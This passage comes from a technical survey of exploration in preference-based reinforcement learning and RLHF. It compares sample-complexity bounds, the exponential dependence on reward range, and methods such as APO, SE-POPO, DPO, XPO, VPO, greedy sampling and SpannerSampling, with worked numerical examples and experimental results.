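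The experiment also used far less noise than the theorem requires. The noise scale grew like log t and did not depend on κ, so the good results don't confirm the regret bound. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues list simple control tasks and synthetic feedback as limitations. A simulated judge never gets tired or inconsistent, and it can give a fresh answer each time the learner repeats a question.

### Choosing the prompt as well as the responses

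Answering a single prompt with a language model is a one-step problem if each whole response counts as one action. No environment changes what the person sees after the learner chooses, so the learner can decide exactly what to compare. In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) use this freedom to choose both the prompt and the two responses.

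Their algorithm, APO, assumes that rewards are linear in d known features, such as the output of a language model's second-to-last layer. In every round, it picks the prompt and pair of responses with the largest

‖φ(x, a) − φ(x, a′)‖_H⁻¹,

where x is the prompt and a and a′ are the responses. The matrix H plays the role of Σ in PR-LSVI, except that each past comparison counts in proportion to the slope of the logistic curve at its estimated reward difference. Very lopsided comparisons therefore count for little.

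This is the same kind of search that makes Dueling RL intractable when the learner has to choose between policies, but here the learner can go through a list of pairs. With 1,000 prompts and 10 candidate responses to each, the list has 45,000 pairs.

After T answers, APO averages its reward estimates and chooses the response with the highest average for each prompt. Das and colleagues prove that the loss on any prompt is at most of order d√(κ/T), ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the reward weights. So getting within ε of the best response to every prompt takes about κd²/ε² answers. RPO, which avoids the exact search, needs d times as many.

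Some other methods choose only part of each comparison. Das and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Mehta and colleagues that picks the prompt and one response but draws the other response at random. Das and colleagues argue that this wastes answers, because a random response will almost always lose. They also mention *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* by Ji, He and Gu (2024), which actively selects responses but not prompts. *ActiveDPO* (2025) applies active selection to direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model.

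Das and colleagues also show how picking prompts at random can fail. Suppose each of a million prompts has a good response and a bad one. The good response's features minus the bad one's are (1, 0) for every prompt except one, where they are (−½, √3/2). The true reward weights are α·(½, √3/2), so the good response's reward is higher by α/2 for every prompt. They set α to about 28, which makes it extremely rare for a comparison to favor the bad response.

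A learner that asks about 10,000 random prompts has at least a 98% chance of missing the odd one and seeing the good response win every time. Its best fit is then the weight vector (α, 0). With these weights, the learner picks the good response for every ordinary prompt but the bad response for the odd one, which loses about 14 units of reward. APO's first two questions would cover both kinds of prompt, since only the odd prompt tests the second feature. If the good response wins both times, as it almost certainly will, the best fit is exactly the true weight vector.

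APO's general bound doesn't show this advantage. With weights this large, κ is about 10¹², so after 10,000 answers the bound on the loss is above 10,000, ignoring constants, although the loss can't exceed 14. The failure of random sampling is also limited to rare prompts. Das and colleagues score a learner by its worst prompt, which here is one prompt in a million. Averaged over all prompts, the random learner loses only about 0.00001.

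## Sample cost that grows exponentially with the reward range

Nearly every guarantee so far contains κ, the inverse of the link function's smallest slope. Let R be the largest possible difference in reward between two trajectories. Under Bradley-Terry,

κ = 2 + eᴿ + e⁻ᴿ,

which is about 5 at R = 1, 22,000 at R = 10 and 4.9 × 10⁸ at R = 20. A bound that is polynomial in κ is therefore exponential in R. Each extra unit of reward range multiplies κ by about 2.7 and κ² by about 7.4.

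### One upset in 22,000 answers

Under Bradley-Terry, κ also equals 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the better trajectory wins the most lopsided comparison. If p is 99%, κ is 101, and if p is 99.9%, κ is 1,001. So κ is roughly the average number of these comparisons needed for the worse trajectory to win once. Until it does, the data contain only wins for the better trajectory, which fit a reward difference of 10 about as well as one of 50. Estimating a reward difference with a standard error of 1 takes about 4 comparisons if the trajectories are equally good and about 22,000 if their rewards differ by 10.

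Often the learner doesn't need to know how much better a good trajectory is than a bad one, but it does if it ranks two good trajectories by comparing each with a bad one. Suppose two trajectories have rewards of 10 and 8, and the learner compares each with a trajectory whose reward is 0. The first wins 99.995% of the time and the second 99.97%, so it takes thousands of comparisons to tell which is better. If the learner compares them with each other, the better one wins 88% of the time, and the majority of five comparisons is right 98.6% of the time.

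The number of samples needed is a separate problem from the exponential running time of Dueling RL and PbOP. A better search method could reduce the running time without new data, but more computation can't supply information the learner lacks. An algorithm can have either problem without the other. PR-LSVI has a bound that grows with κ even though it runs in polynomial time per round, while PbOP's bound for linear preferences doesn't contain κ, but the algorithm has no practical implementation.

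Two common assumptions hide this exponential growth. The first is that a trajectory's total reward is at most 1, which keeps κ at about 5. Under Bradley-Terry, this means that people prefer the best trajectory to the worst at most 73% of the time. Dividing larger rewards by R doesn't help much, because it makes the link function steeper in the middle and only reduces κ from about eᴿ to about eᴿ/R.

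The second assumption is a linear link, which Schlaginhaufen and colleagues identify as the reason PbOP's bound avoids κ. A straight line that rises from 0 to 1 as the reward difference goes from −R to R has κ = 2R. But with R = 20, an option whose reward is higher by 2 wins only 55% of comparisons, instead of 88% under a logistic link. The linear model doesn't fit people who nearly always agree about moderately large reward differences.

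### Moving κ out of the main term

Researchers first reduced the dependence on κ in logistic bandits, where a learner picks an option and receives a yes-or-no answer. *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) gives one algorithm with regret of order d√(κT) and another with regret of order d√T + κd², ignoring logarithms. Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes (2020), in *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, improved the regret to d√(T/κ) in the most favourable cases and proved a matching lower bound. A large κ can help there because regret is measured in missed yeses, and when the best options nearly always get a yes, choosing a slightly worse one loses few of them. This benefit doesn't carry over when regret is measured in units of hidden reward.

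For comparisons, *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) gives a regret bound of order d√T + κ²d², ignoring logarithms and the size of the reward weights, when no adversary tampers with the answers. The proof adds up the inverse slopes at the learner's comparisons. This total would be 4T if every comparison were between equally good options, and the excess over 4T grows only with √T and the regret. A learner with low regret mostly compares good options with each other, so most of the answers it receives are informative.

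The κ² term is incurred only once, but it is large. At R = 10 it is about 5 × 10⁸ before multiplying by d², so it exceeds the √T term in any run of realistic length. *Shuffle and Joint Differential Privacy for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) also keeps κ out of its √T term, but notes that κ can grow exponentially with the size of the parameters. Removing the exponential entirely requires a better method for the early rounds, when the learner still compares good options with bad ones.

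### A reference that improves in stages

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, avoid this exponential growth for a language model that answers a prompt with a single response. They point out that one response often beats another almost every time, for example when a question has only one correct answer. Some earlier methods draw the second response in each comparison from the starting model. As the trained model improves, its responses beat the starting model's nearly every time, even when they are far from the best.

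Their algorithm, SE-POPO, repeatedly runs a subroutine called POPO. During each run, POPO keeps one policy, the sampler, fixed. In every round it draws a prompt, takes one response from the current policy and one from the sampler, and asks which is better. It then chooses the reward model that maximizes

log-likelihood of the answers + α × predicted chance of beating the sampler,

where the prediction is for the policy that this reward model favours. The second term is a form of optimism, but about the chance of winning, which the answers measure directly. Over T rounds, POPO's regret in chances of beating the sampler is of order √(dT log N), where N is the number of candidate reward models and d is a number of features. It doesn't depend on R. (The published setting of α is upside down, and the proof works with its reciprocal.)

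Low regret of this kind means little if the sampler is poor. Against a sampler worth 0, playing a response worth 8 instead of 10 costs only 0.0003 in the chance of winning. Chen, Chen and colleagues therefore prove a lemma that shows when winning chances do control reward. Let y* be the best response, y the learner's and y′ the sampler's. If y is better than y′ by at most 1, then

r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20R · [Pr(y* beats y′) − Pr(y beats y′)].

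The proof uses the fact that y wins at most 73% of the time. If y* wins more than 80% of the time, the bracket is at least 0.05, so the right-hand side is at least R, the most reward any response can lose. The same is true if y wins less than 45% of the time, because y* always wins at least half. In the remaining case, both leads over y′ are between −½ and 3/2, where the logistic curve is steep enough to prove the result.

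SE-POPO reaches a suitable sampler in stages. Suppose the starting model's responses have reward 0 and the best response has reward 20. The best response beats the starting model's almost every time, so after enough rounds the responses from POPO's policy do too, which means they are usually better than the starting model's by more than 1. That improvement is enough for this stage, even if POPO can't yet distinguish a reward of 10 from a reward of 20. SE-POPO then uses the new policy as the next sampler and repeats. After about R stages, the sampler is within 1 of the best on most prompts, and a last run of POPO can find a nearly optimal policy.

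The total number of comparisons is of order

d·R⁷·log N/ε².

The seventh power of R comes from adding up failures across stages. In each stage, the sampler fails to improve on a share of prompts that is at most of order R√(d/T), ignoring log N. Over R stages this adds up to R²√(d/T). A failure can lower the reward by R, so the final policy falls short by about R³√(d/T). Getting this below ε takes dR⁶/ε² rounds in each of the R stages, or dR⁷/ε² in total.

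This proves that the exponential dependence on R isn't necessary, but R⁷ is also large. At R = 10, R⁷ is 10 million, while κ is about 22,000. Ignoring constants and the other factors, R⁷ is smaller than κ only when R is above about 21.5, where the worst response would beat the best about once in two billion comparisons. R⁷ is smaller than κ² from about R = 7, but the bounds for RPO and APO are linear in κ, so the polynomial bound does not obviously improve on them at moderate reward ranges.

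### Another place for the exponential

The theorem also assumes that the chance of winning is linear in d features of the prompt and the two responses. This is stronger than assuming linear rewards, because the logistic function makes the chance of winning nonlinear in the rewards. For one prompt and a short list of A responses, A² features are always enough, up to scaling. For larger problems, Chen, Chen and colleagues replace d with a general measure, similar to an eluder dimension, of how well past data predict a new policy's chance of beating the sampler.

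That measure can itself grow exponentially with R. Suppose the sampler's response is worth 3R/4, and each of N candidate reward functions gives R to a different response and at most R/2 to the others. The learner finds out almost nothing about the other responses by testing one, because under most candidates it loses to the sampler's response. The measure is then at least of order min(N, e^(R/2)). If rewards are linear in m features, N can grow exponentially with m. The general theorem's bound is therefore not polynomial in R for every linear reward class, although a different choice of comparisons might still make such problems easy.

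Chen, Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, an open language model, for three rounds with a reward model in place of human judges. On held-out prompts, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for XPO, which uses a reward-based exploration bonus, and 72.4% for iterative DPO, which has no bonus. All three methods drew both responses from the latest policy, so these small differences reflect the bonus, and the experiments did not test the staged sampler.

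A separate test of the sampler is more informative. After three rounds of iterative DPO, drawing both responses from the latest policy gave a 91.2% win rate over the starting model, compared with 89.4% when the second response came from the starting model. The average reward differed much more, at −0.02 for the first method and −2.63 for the second. (The published table swaps these two averages, but the accompanying text and the main results fit the order given here.) This is expected with a flat link function, since a policy that already beats the starting model about 90% of the time can improve a lot without winning much more often.

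### Comparisons that miss the important difference

In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) prove that two earlier ways of choosing comparisons can fail for exponentially many rounds. They study the usual objective for language models, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. The best policy for a reward function r chooses response a with probability proportional to π_ref(a)·e^(r(a)/β), where π_ref is the starting model. When β is small, a modest difference in reward can make one response far more likely than another. They cite a best β of about 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT.

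Their first target is value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), which Chen, Chi and colleagues also describe. VPO draws both responses from the current policy. When fitting the reward, it adds a bonus for reward functions under which some policy scores far above a fixed calibration policy. The calibration policy sets the reward's zero point, which comparisons don't determine.

Suppose response a₀ has reward 1, a₁ and a₂ have reward 0, the starting model picks evenly among them, and the calibration policy chooses a₀ more than half the time. With probability 4/9, the first comparison doesn't include a₀. The most optimistic reward function then gives a₀ a reward of 0 and at least one of the others the highest reward allowed, r_max, because this maximizes the new policy's advantage over the calibration policy. The new policy chooses a₀ with probability below e^(−r_max/β), so the next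 comparison almost certainly doesn't include a₀ either.

Li and Yan show that, with probability at least 0.16, the learner stays at least ½ below the best value for e^(r_max/β)/2 rounds. With r_max = 1, that is 11,000 rounds for β = 0.1 and 2.6 × 10²¹ for β = 0.02. This happens because the learner never compares a₀ with another action. Any such comparison would be informative, since the true rewards differ by at most 1, so the flat link function is not the cause. The example depends on the calibration policy, and a uniform one would make optimism favour a₀.

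Their second target is comparing the current policy with the starting model, which is how they interpret XPO and a similar algorithm called SELM. Suppose the starting model almost always gives a response worth 0, and gives each of two good responses, worth r_max and r_max − 2, with probability 1/M. Both good responses beat the worthless one almost every time, so the learner rates them equally. Li and Yan prove that this can last for the smaller of M and e^(r_max)/2 rounds. They guarantee a shortfall of only 0.01 per round, with probability 1/64, but when β is small, a learner that splits its choices evenly loses about 1 per round. (The proof treats the second response as only 1 below the best. Shortening the exponential limit by a factor of e repairs it.)

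Their own algorithm uses the current policy as the calibration policy for the next one and compares a response from each policy. Optimism favours responses whose lead over the current policy is uncertain, and the comparison measures that lead. PR-LSVI also compares successive policies, but its published bound still contains κ. In the second example, the learner soon compares the two good responses with each other and sees the better one win 88% of the time.

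With A possible responses to a single prompt and no penalty (β = 0), regret is of order (A^(3/2)·r_max^(3/2) + A²·r_max)·√T, up to logarithms. With a penalty, it is of order

T^((β+1)/(β+2)),

multiplied by M^β and a polynomial in A, r_max and log T. The exponent is 0.505 for β = 0.02 and 2/3 for β = 1. Here M limits how badly the starting model can disagree with people. When people clearly prefer one response to another, the starting model must give the preferred one at least 1/M times the other's probability. If M is a million, M^β is only 1.3 for β = 0.02, but it is a million for β = 1.

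Li and Yan conjecture that removing the exponential when β is fixed requires a slower rate in T. The SE-POPO theorem is consistent with this because it lets β shrink faster than 1/√T. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) makes the opposite tradeoff, with regret that grows only like log T but contains a factor of e^η, where a larger η means a weaker penalty.

The proof covers only bandits with a finite list of responses, and its bound is polynomial in the number of responses, A. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the bound gives no useful guarantee there.

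The exponential factor can easily return, as it does in a later method by Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026). In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they add a bonus for pairs of responses unlike those in past comparisons. Their theoretical bonus contains the inverse of the link function's smallest slope, and this inverse grows like e^S if reward differences can be as large as S. With a bonus that large, nearly every response looks certain to win. In practice, they replace this factor with a hand-chosen constant divided by the typical uncertainty of past comparisons.

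### Several steps and random outcomes

As of October 2026, there seems to be no method for multi-step problems with unknown transitions under Bradley-Terry that runs in polynomial time and has a sample cost polynomial in R. PR-LSVI and RPO handle several steps, but their regret bounds contain √κ. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that a different confidence set initially avoids this factor, but that it returns in the regret bound. Chen, Chen and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work, and Li and Yan leave even the case of multiple prompts to future work. Neither paper gives a running-time guarantee. In Li and Yan's algorithm, the likelihood is concave but the bonus is convex, so standard convex optimization may not find the maximum.

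If outcomes are random, no method can solve every such problem with a number of samples polynomial in R, as a small example shows. Suppose there are three trajectories, A, B and C, worth 0, 10 and either 20 or 18. The learner chooses between B for certain and a gamble that gives C with probability 10/19 and A otherwise. On average, the gamble is worth about 10.5 if C is worth 20 and about 9.5 if C is worth 18, so the wrong choice loses about half a unit.

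Only comparisons involving C can help determine whether it is worth 20 or 18, and comparisons with B are the most informative. C loses to B about once in 22,000 comparisons if it is worth 20, and about once in 3,000 if it is worth 18. A learner therefore needs at least about 1,700 comparisons to choose correctly three times out of four in both cases. If B is worth R/2 and C is worth R or R − 2, the number of comparisons needed grows like e^(R/2), even when the learner knows all the transitions and has unlimited computing power.

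SE-POPO avoids this difficulty because it only has to find the best response to each prompt, which requires only the order of the rewards. When transitions are random, a learner may have to weigh a large gain against a large loss, so it needs to know their sizes. It could measure a large difference by adding up smaller ones if the environment offered trajectories of intermediate value. A polynomial guarantee for random transitions would need an assumption of this kind, or a link function less flat than the logistic.

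When transitions are unknown but deterministic, Xu and colleagues' state-by-state method comes close to meeting all three requirements. It compares actions directly and only has to learn which is better. Under Bradley-Terry with large R, a trajectory whose reward is higher by x wins with probability at least about ½ + x/(2R), which satisfies their main assumption. The number of comparisons should therefore grow roughly like R² instead of eᴿ. But the method needs a state space small enough to list and a person who can judge partial trajectories.

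## Exploration when the learner is a language model

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of one) at a time. This is a decision process in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action appends a token to that text. The learner knows these transitions in advance, so it only has to learn what people prefer. Since the state contains everything written so far, the decision process can represent preferences that depend on the whole response.

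Exploration is difficult for a language model because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, so it cannot try them all. But training begins with a model that already writes fluent text, and the usual objective penalizes moving far from it. How much this helps exploration depends on how often the starting model writes the best responses.

### A policy that doubles as a reward model

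The regularized objective for a policy π is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt, y is a response and π_ref is the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the responses that π produces. As before, the best policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)·e^(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model gives response A 99% of the time and response B 1% of the time, B's reward is 0.5 higher, and β = 0.1. The best policy then multiplies the odds of B by e⁵, or about 148, and gives B 60% of the time.

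The formula also works backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

In the example, the two log-ratios are 4.09 for B and −0.91 for A. They differ by 5, and multiplying by β recovers the reward difference of 0.5. The term with Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this to fit the policy to people's answers directly. For each comparison between a winner y⁺ and a loser y⁻, its loss is

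−log Φ(β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)]),

where Φ is the logistic function. This is maximum likelihood under Bradley-Terry, with the reward written in terms of the policy.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) extends an observation that the formula also holds when each token is a separate action. The best policy's log-ratios, summed over the tokens of a response, equal the response's total reward divided by β, minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The learner therefore doesn't have to work out which token earned the reward, a problem that made exploration hard for earlier preference learners. The formula requires deterministic transitions, so it no longer holds for each trajectory in a conversation, where the user's replies are unpredictable. Xie and colleagues believe that DPO's loss would need to change in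 that setting.

### Why sampling from the current policy can fail

Online DPO repeatedly fits a policy to all the comparisons so far, then draws two responses from that policy and has someone compare them. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration, because new responses appear only through the policy's randomness.

They prove that it can fail even with a single prompt and two possible responses. If β is below about 0.087, there is a starting model for which, with a probability that doesn't depend on β, every policy the learner produces stays at least ⅛ below the best value for ½·e^(1/(8β)) rounds. That is about 260 rounds for β = 0.02 and 134,000 for β = 0.01. The starting model almost never gives the better response, so the learner has no comparisons that involve it and doesn't learn to make it more likely. The same argument applies to DPO on a fixed dataset sampled from the starting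 model.

### One extra term in the loss

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO) adds a bonus to DPO's loss. In every round it draws one response from the current policy and another, ỹ, from the starting model. After a person compares them, it chooses the policy that minimizes

DPO loss + α·Σᵢ log π(ỹᵢ | xᵢ),

where the sum covers all the starting model's responses so far and α sets the size of the bonus. The new term lowers the probability of responses that the starting model typically gives, which leaves more probability for the rest.

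In the example with A and B, ỹ is nearly always A. While the learner has no comparisons between A and B, nothing in DPO's loss counteracts the bonus, and the policy shifts towards B. The policy then generates B, and a person compares it with A. If B loses, the DPO term makes A likely again.

The bonus looks as if it only encourages variety, but it is a form of optimism. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, show why with VPO, which fits the reward function by maximizing

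log-likelihood of the answers + α·J*(r),

where J*(r) is the highest value of the regularized objective that any policy can achieve if r is the true reward. Li and Yan interpret this as a relaxed version of optimism over a confidence set.

Cen and colleagues fix the calibration policy's average reward at zero. For the policy π_r that is best under r, the quantity r(x, y) − β log(π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) equals β log Z(x) for every response. Its average over the calibration policy's responses is therefore J*(r). The reward part averages to zero, which leaves

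J*(r) = −β·E_cal[log π_r(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)].

If the starting model is also the calibration policy, the best policy in the example gives J* = −0.1 × (0.99 × (−0.91) + 0.01 × 4.09), or about 0.086. A policy that makes the usual responses much less likely corresponds to a reward function that gives other responses much higher reward. VPO can therefore add αβ·E_cal[log π(y | x)] to DPO's loss, without fitting a reward model or estimating uncertainty explicitly.

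When the calibration policy is the starting model, VPO's bonus is almost the same as XPO's. The main difference is that VPO draws both responses from the current policy. Xie and colleagues warn that if XPO did this, it could explore badly at small β, even when the starting model has good coverage. For fixed datasets, VPO reverses the sign of its bonus. This makes the learner pessimistic, so it avoids responses that look good only because it has little data about them.

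### What the bonuses guarantee

The guarantee for XPO depends on the coverability of the policy class, which is the smallest number C for which some single distribution gives every response at least 1/C of the probability that any policy in the class gives it. If there are only two possible responses, C is at most 2 however lopsided the starting model is, because a distribution that gives each response probability 1/2 meets this condition. The learner doesn't need to know the distribution, which appears only in the analysis.

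If the class Π contains the best policy, XPO gets within ε of the best value after about

C·log|Π|/ε²

comparisons. This omits logarithms, a factor for how far the policies' log-ratios can range, and a factor exponential in the reward range. There is no factor of e^(1/β), so XPO avoids the delay that Online DPO suffers in the two-response problem.

Cen and colleagues prove a √T regret bound for VPO with linear rewards, but the bound contains a factor of e^(2B + B/β), where B bounds the size of the reward weights. With B = 1, this factor is about 160,000 for β = 0.1 and 4 × 10²² for β = 0.02. Their small bandit experiments don't test such small values of β. In a problem with ten responses, rewards between 0 and 1, and β = 1, a well-chosen bonus raised regret slightly in the first 100 rounds but lowered it in the long run. At that β, the best policy differs little from the starting model, and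 exploration is easy.

XPO's guarantee also assumes that the learner finds the global minimum of the loss in every round. To see why this is hard, consider the log-linear policies

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)·e^(θ·φ(x, y)/β).

DPO's loss involves only the difference between two log-probabilities, so the normalizing constant cancels. What remains is logistic regression, a convex problem. The bonus contains the log-probability of a single response, which keeps the normalizing constant:

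β log π_θ(ỹ | x) = β log π_ref(ỹ | x) + θ·φ(x, ỹ) − β log Σ_y π_ref(y | x)·e^(θ·φ(x, y)/β).

The loss subtracts its last term, which is a convex function of θ. This can make the loss non-convex, so gradient descent may stop far from the global minimum. As β approaches zero, the subtracted term approaches the largest value of θ·φ(x, y) over all responses. The learner then has to maximize a convex function, much like in the optimistic step that Efroni and colleagues replaced with noise. According to Xie and colleagues, the loss is convex when β is large compared with the reward range, which is also when exploration matters least.

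XPO is easy to run because its loss is differentiable and requires only a one-line change to existing code. Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B for three rounds with a preference model as the judge. The model trained with XPO scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, two chat benchmarks, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 for the same procedure without the bonus. A model trained with four times as many generated responses scored 31.7 and 23.1. Xie and colleagues caution that win rates can vary by 3 to 4 points between training runs, which is more than the improvement from the bonus on either benchmark.

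### When the penalty makes a bonus unnecessary

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* appears to reach the opposite conclusion. In each round, its algorithm fits a reward function by maximum likelihood and computes the best regularized policy for it. It then compares a response from that policy with one from the starting model. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this algorithm is XPO without the bonus, yet its regret grows only as log T.

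This works because the penalty limits how far the best policy can move from the starting model. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the formula for π* implies that each response is at least e^(−1/β) times and at most e^(1/β) times as likely under the best policy as under the starting model. Any response that the best policy gives with non-negligible probability will therefore eventually appear in samples from the starting model. Without a penalty, the best policy may always give a response that the starting model never produces.

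The penalty also reduces the loss from small errors in the reward function. The regularized objective is smooth near its maximum, so acting on a slightly wrong reward function loses at most about 1/β times the average squared error. An error of 0.1 can cause a loss of 0.1 without a penalty, but at most about 0.01 with β = 1. Over T rounds, the squared errors add up to only about log T, while the errors themselves can add up to √T. With β = 0.01, however, the bound for the same error of 0.1 rises to 1, which is too large to guarantee anything.

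The full regret bound is of order

e^(1/β)·d·log(NT/δ),

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and d is their eluder dimension. The exponential factor determines when the result is useful. Suppose d times the logarithm is 100, and compare the bound with a √T bound of √(100T), ignoring constants. At β = 1, the greedy bound is lower after about 740 rounds. At β = 0.1, it is lower only after about 50 billion.

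So the greedy result and the failure of Online DPO do not conflict. Both allow the number of rounds to grow exponentially with 1/β. The penalty can replace deliberate exploration when β is comparable to the range of rewards, but a weak penalty guarantees too little. The result for fixed datasets shows the same pattern. If both responses in every pair come from the starting model, the number of comparisons that guarantees an ε-optimal policy under Bradley-Terry is

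(6/β)·e^(2/β + 1)·log(N/δ)/ε.

The factor in front of log(N/δ)/ε is about 120 for β = 1 and 8 × 10¹⁰ for β = 0.1.

The greedy method also works for general preferences that no reward function explains. It fits a preference function and plays the equilibrium of a regularized game between two policies, again with regret of order log T. In simulations with six possible responses and β = 1, greedy sampling had only slightly higher total regret than optimistic methods. At that β the probability of a response can change by a factor of at most 2.7, so these simulations provide little evidence about weak penalties.

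### Coverage and computing time

A limit of e^(1/β) is the worst case. What matters for a particular problem is how unlikely the best policy's responses really are under the starting model. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure this by the coverage coefficient

C_cov = the largest value of π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over all prompts and responses.

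C_cov is roughly the number of responses the learner must draw from the starting model before a good one appears. In the example, the best policy gives B 60% of the time and the starting model gives it 1%, so C_cov is about 60. Unlike coverability, C_cov depends on the starting model.

Foster and colleagues measure feedback by the number of times the learner queries the reward of a response, and computation by the number of calls it makes to a sampling oracle, which generates responses. The weak version of the oracle samples only from the starting model, which is possible with any language model, while the strong version can sample from any policy in the class. The feedback is a reward instead of a comparison, but their main algorithms use two responses per prompt and extend readily to comparisons.

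They study log-linear policies with d features, a class that includes language models in which training changes only the last layer. Restricting the analysis to this class is a large simplification, although they cite some evidence that training after the initial stage changes deep networks in a similarly simple way.

Their first result is a lower bound. Any algorithm that accesses the model through the oracle needs at least about

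min(C_cov, e^(R/β))

samples, where R is the largest possible reward. This holds even with the strong oracle and however many rewards the learner sees. Tilting the model towards better responses could make them common, but the learner would first have to know which way to tilt it.

The lower bound on samples does not apply to feedback. XPO needs only about d²/ε² rewards in this setting, even if the starting model almost never produces a good response. Online DPO can need as many rewards as the lower bound on samples, because it sends every response it generates for feedback. If a correct proof appears once in a million attempts, Online DPO may have to send about a million attempts to a judge. A better algorithm could send far fewer, but it would still have to generate about a million.

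This barrier to efficient computation comes from the model itself, whereas most of the earlier ones came from searches over policies or reward functions. A better search can't remove it within the framework. A learner could avoid it only by using something other than samples, such as the network's structure or a library of known proofs.

### Exploring while the model generates

Foster and colleagues propose SpannerSampling, which comes close to this limit using only the weak oracle. The number of rewards it needs is polynomial in d, 1/β and 1/ε and does not depend on coverage. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in C_cov and the number of rewards.

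The algorithm narrows the search by generating a large batch of responses from the starting model and looking for the most informative ones only within that batch. In the example, a batch of 300 responses contains B at least once about 95% of the time. The algorithm then gets feedback on only the few responses whose features it has the least data on, so a large batch needn't require much feedback.

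SpannerSampling also uses computation at inference time, when the model generates text, to tilt its learned policies towards exploration. Rejection sampling is a simple way to tilt a model without retraining it. The learner draws responses from the starting model and keeps each with a probability proportional to the ratio of its tilted probability to its original one. If the largest ratio is 60, it takes about 60 draws on average to keep one response.

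XPO and similar methods instead explore during training, by changing the loss, fitting a new policy from the class and generating responses from it. Foster and colleagues call this proper exploration, because every policy the learner uses belongs to the class. They prove that no proper method can match SpannerSampling's guarantees in polynomial time, even if the running time may also grow polynomially with C_cov. This result applies to every loss that produces a policy in the class, so a better optimizer for XPO's non-convex loss would not be a general solution.

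The result concerns the hardest log-linear problems, so XPO's bonus may still help in a typical training run. It gives a theoretical reason for using computation to generate and select responses, which many practitioners already do.

The table compares what the four approaches need, ignoring logarithms and the reward range.

| Method | Feedback | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | At least C_cov in the worst case | Polynomial in each round |
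| Greedy sampling | Grows with e^(1/β) | No search for a bonus, but must sample from the fitted policy |
| XPO | Polynomial, regardless of C_cov | Non-convex loss with no known polynomial method |
| SpannerSampling | Polynomial, regardless of C_cov | Polynomial in C_cov |

Coverage can worsen exponentially with response length. Suppose the best policy makes each of 100 tokens twice as likely as the starting model does. It then makes the whole response 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as likely. Foster and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, a learner that explores token by token can rely on coverage of single tokens instead of whole responses.

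This requires the learner to return to any partial response it has reached, which is easy for a language model because it can read the same text again. It also requires the best regularized value of each next token to be linear in known features. Kane and colleagues proved that learning is hard under a similar assumption, but here the values include the KL penalty. Someone would have to find such features for real text, and a model's linear last layer doesn't automatically provide them.

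### Fewer than 20,000 labels

In the largest experiment on this question, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts covering writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects, with one comparison per prompt (*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, 2026). A separate reward model, based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, simulated the human raters using the Bradley-Terry model.

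Their baseline, offline RLHF, collects all comparisons from the starting model, then fits a reward model and trains the policy. A periodic version retrains both models from scratch after every 400 batches of 64 comparisons. An online version updates both models after every batch. The exploring version adds a measure of uncertainty to the online version.

The exploring learner draws 16 responses to each prompt, which form 120 possible pairs. It measures uncertainty with an ensemble of 100 small networks attached to the reward model's main network. For each pair, each small network predicts the probability that the first response wins. The learner sends the rater the pair for which these predictions vary most.

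For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the pair with the lowest variance was two ways of saying "positive". The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "neutral", and only a comparison of that pair could teach the learner much.

The policy update makes a response more likely in proportion to its predicted chance of winning minus ½. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the update prevented the collapse without lowering the learning rate.

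The exploring learner needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline RLHF with 200,000. Each model's score was how often the simulated rater preferred its responses to the starting model's on 1,000 held-out prompts. According to the paper, earlier work on active exploration reported gains of two to five times with a narrower range of prompts.

The tenfold gain can't be credited to exploration alone, because the winning method also updates its models continuously, uses the nudge and generates more responses. In the online design, each comparison involves about 32 generated responses, 16 for choosing the pair and 16 for an extra policy update. The method saves human effort partly by using more computation, as SpannerSampling does.

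The paper's figure of a 1,000-fold gain is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted each method's win rate after n comparisons with the curve

1 − 0.5·(n/a)^(−b)

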